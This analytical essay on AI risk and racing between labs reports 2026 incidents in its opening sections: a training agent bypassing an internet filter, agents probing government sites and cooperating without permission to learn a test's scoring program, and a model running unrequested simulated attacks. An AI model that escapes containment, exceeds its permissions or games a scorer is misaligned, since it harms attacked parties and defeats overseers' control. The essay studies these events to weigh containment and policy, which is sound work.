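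On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in training got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused other training of its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). The Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to earlier incidents, in which agents had probed American government websites. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that later that month OpenAI shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

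Advocates of learning by use can fairly cite these events. The failures were limited, people noticed them, and two fiercely competing companies gave up time and revenue to deal with them. The shelved release is close to what Guerreiro and colleagues recommend, a trial followed by a decision to withdraw. None of the agents caused anything like ruin, and a purely theoretical study might never have shown that hundreds of agents would cooperate without permission.

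The same events also show how slow detection can be. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents a week after it ended and four days after the victim announced it. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Agents trying to stay hidden, or to keep copies of themselves running elsewhere, would presumably have been harder to find and stop. The safeguards OpenAI added over the summer did not prevent the escape in September, which used a different gap.

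A short run of contained failures is weak evidence of how often containment fails. The attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's three break-ins and the September escape make five incidents, all contained. By the method used earlier for past technologies, that record is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with containment failing as much as 45 percent of the time, though the true rate may be lower.

The next incidents may also involve more capable systems. The British government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The model carried out an unrequested attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier OpenAI model, as The Next Web (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. A comparison of two models doesn't establish a trend, and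 the public version has the safeguards on. But if newer models overstep more often, past success in containing older ones is weak evidence that future incidents can be contained.

It would be just as wrong to treat a break-in as evidence that AI can destroy humanity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides such a disaster into stages: a failure has to spread widely, people have to fail to stop it, and the survivors have to be unable to recover. The paper points out that evidence for one stage does not automatically support the others. The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that agents sometimes exceed their instructions and that companies can miss it for days. None involved a system that people tried and failed to shut down, so they don't show how likely such a failure is or whether anyone could recover from it.

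### When a rival will not wait

OpenAI and Anthropic could each stop their own training, but neither could stop the other's. Many people think this makes stopping pointless, because a less careful company would take the lead if a careful one paused. The same argument applies between countries, and it is the main practical obstacle to taking small steps. In economic theory, an investor who faces extreme uncertainty should normally wait. Tan observes in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China are speeding up instead, although both acknowledge that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan explains this as a race to be first.

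A simple example shows how two companies could both run a race that they expect to lose by. Suppose that if either company builds the technology, there is a 40 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs each of them 100. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets a prize, and two racing companies have equal chances of winning. The average result for one company is then as follows:

| | Prize of 50 | Prize of 100 |
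|---|---|---|
| Both companies race | −25 | −10 |
| Only this company races | −10 | 20 |
| Only the rival races | −40 | −40 |
| Neither races | 0 | 0 |

With either prize, a company should race if its rival does, because staying out does not protect it from the catastrophe. But both would be better off if neither raced. If the prize is 100, each is tempted to race even if the other doesn't, so an agreement not to race needs penalties. If the prize is 50, neither wants to race alone, so each only needs to be confident that the other has stopped.

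*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* criticizes people who assume that the race is of the harder kind, including Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". Which kind it is depends on what the players believe about the danger. If both are sure that the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent, they may be able to agree. If one company thinks the chance is 5 percent and the prize is 50, it expects to gain 42.5 by racing alone and 18.75 even if both race. It therefore has no interest in an agreement, even one that is easy to check. Better evidence about the danger could do more for cooperation than better inspections.

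*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. Each company divides limited resources between safety and speed, which raises its chance of arriving first. In the model, dividing the same total resources among more companies shifts them towards speed and makes catastrophe more likely when AGI arrives. Above a certain market size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

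Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list remedies that might help in some circumstances, including mergers, limits on resources, ways for companies to commit themselves, and a cautious public competitor. Mergers would reduce the pressure to race but would concentrate control of AI in fewer hands, which is what Vitalik Buterin most wants to avoid.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, proposes three steps for dealing with rivalry. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate how fast they go, and governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match that. Letting evaluators in was the easiest step to take alone, because a company loses little of its lead by doing so. It also prepares for the other two steps, since companies that agree to slow down need a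 way to check whether their rivals have too.

The easiest agreements to check are not the most useful ones. If a pause required all of a company's computers to serve customers, inspectors could verify it by confirming that none of them was training or improving a model. But in Gan's scenario, safety knowledge would grow at only half its usual rate during such a pause. If the computers that had been developing new models did safety research instead, it would grow at more than twice the usual rate, but inspectors would have to confirm that the work really was safety research, which is much harder. A cap on danger would be harder still to check, because inspectors would have to agree on how great the danger is.

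A leader can pause for less time than its lead and still be ahead, so the claim that restraint by one side simply hands over the lead is too strong. If America is four to eight months ahead of China, as the AI Futures Project thinks, a six-week delay across the whole American industry would use up between a sixth and a third of that lead. That would leave less time for a later emergency, so the pause should come when researchers can learn most from it.

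Anthropic's own six-week delay is different because its nearest competitors are American companies that may be only weeks behind, or already ahead. By delaying, Anthropic could lose customers and influence without slowing the industry much. It therefore has a good reason to ask Congress for limits that bind every developer, as Amodei did. But the same risk gives his competitors reason to suspect that the limits would suit Anthropic, and they will probably keep suspecting this unless outsiders can check what each company is doing.
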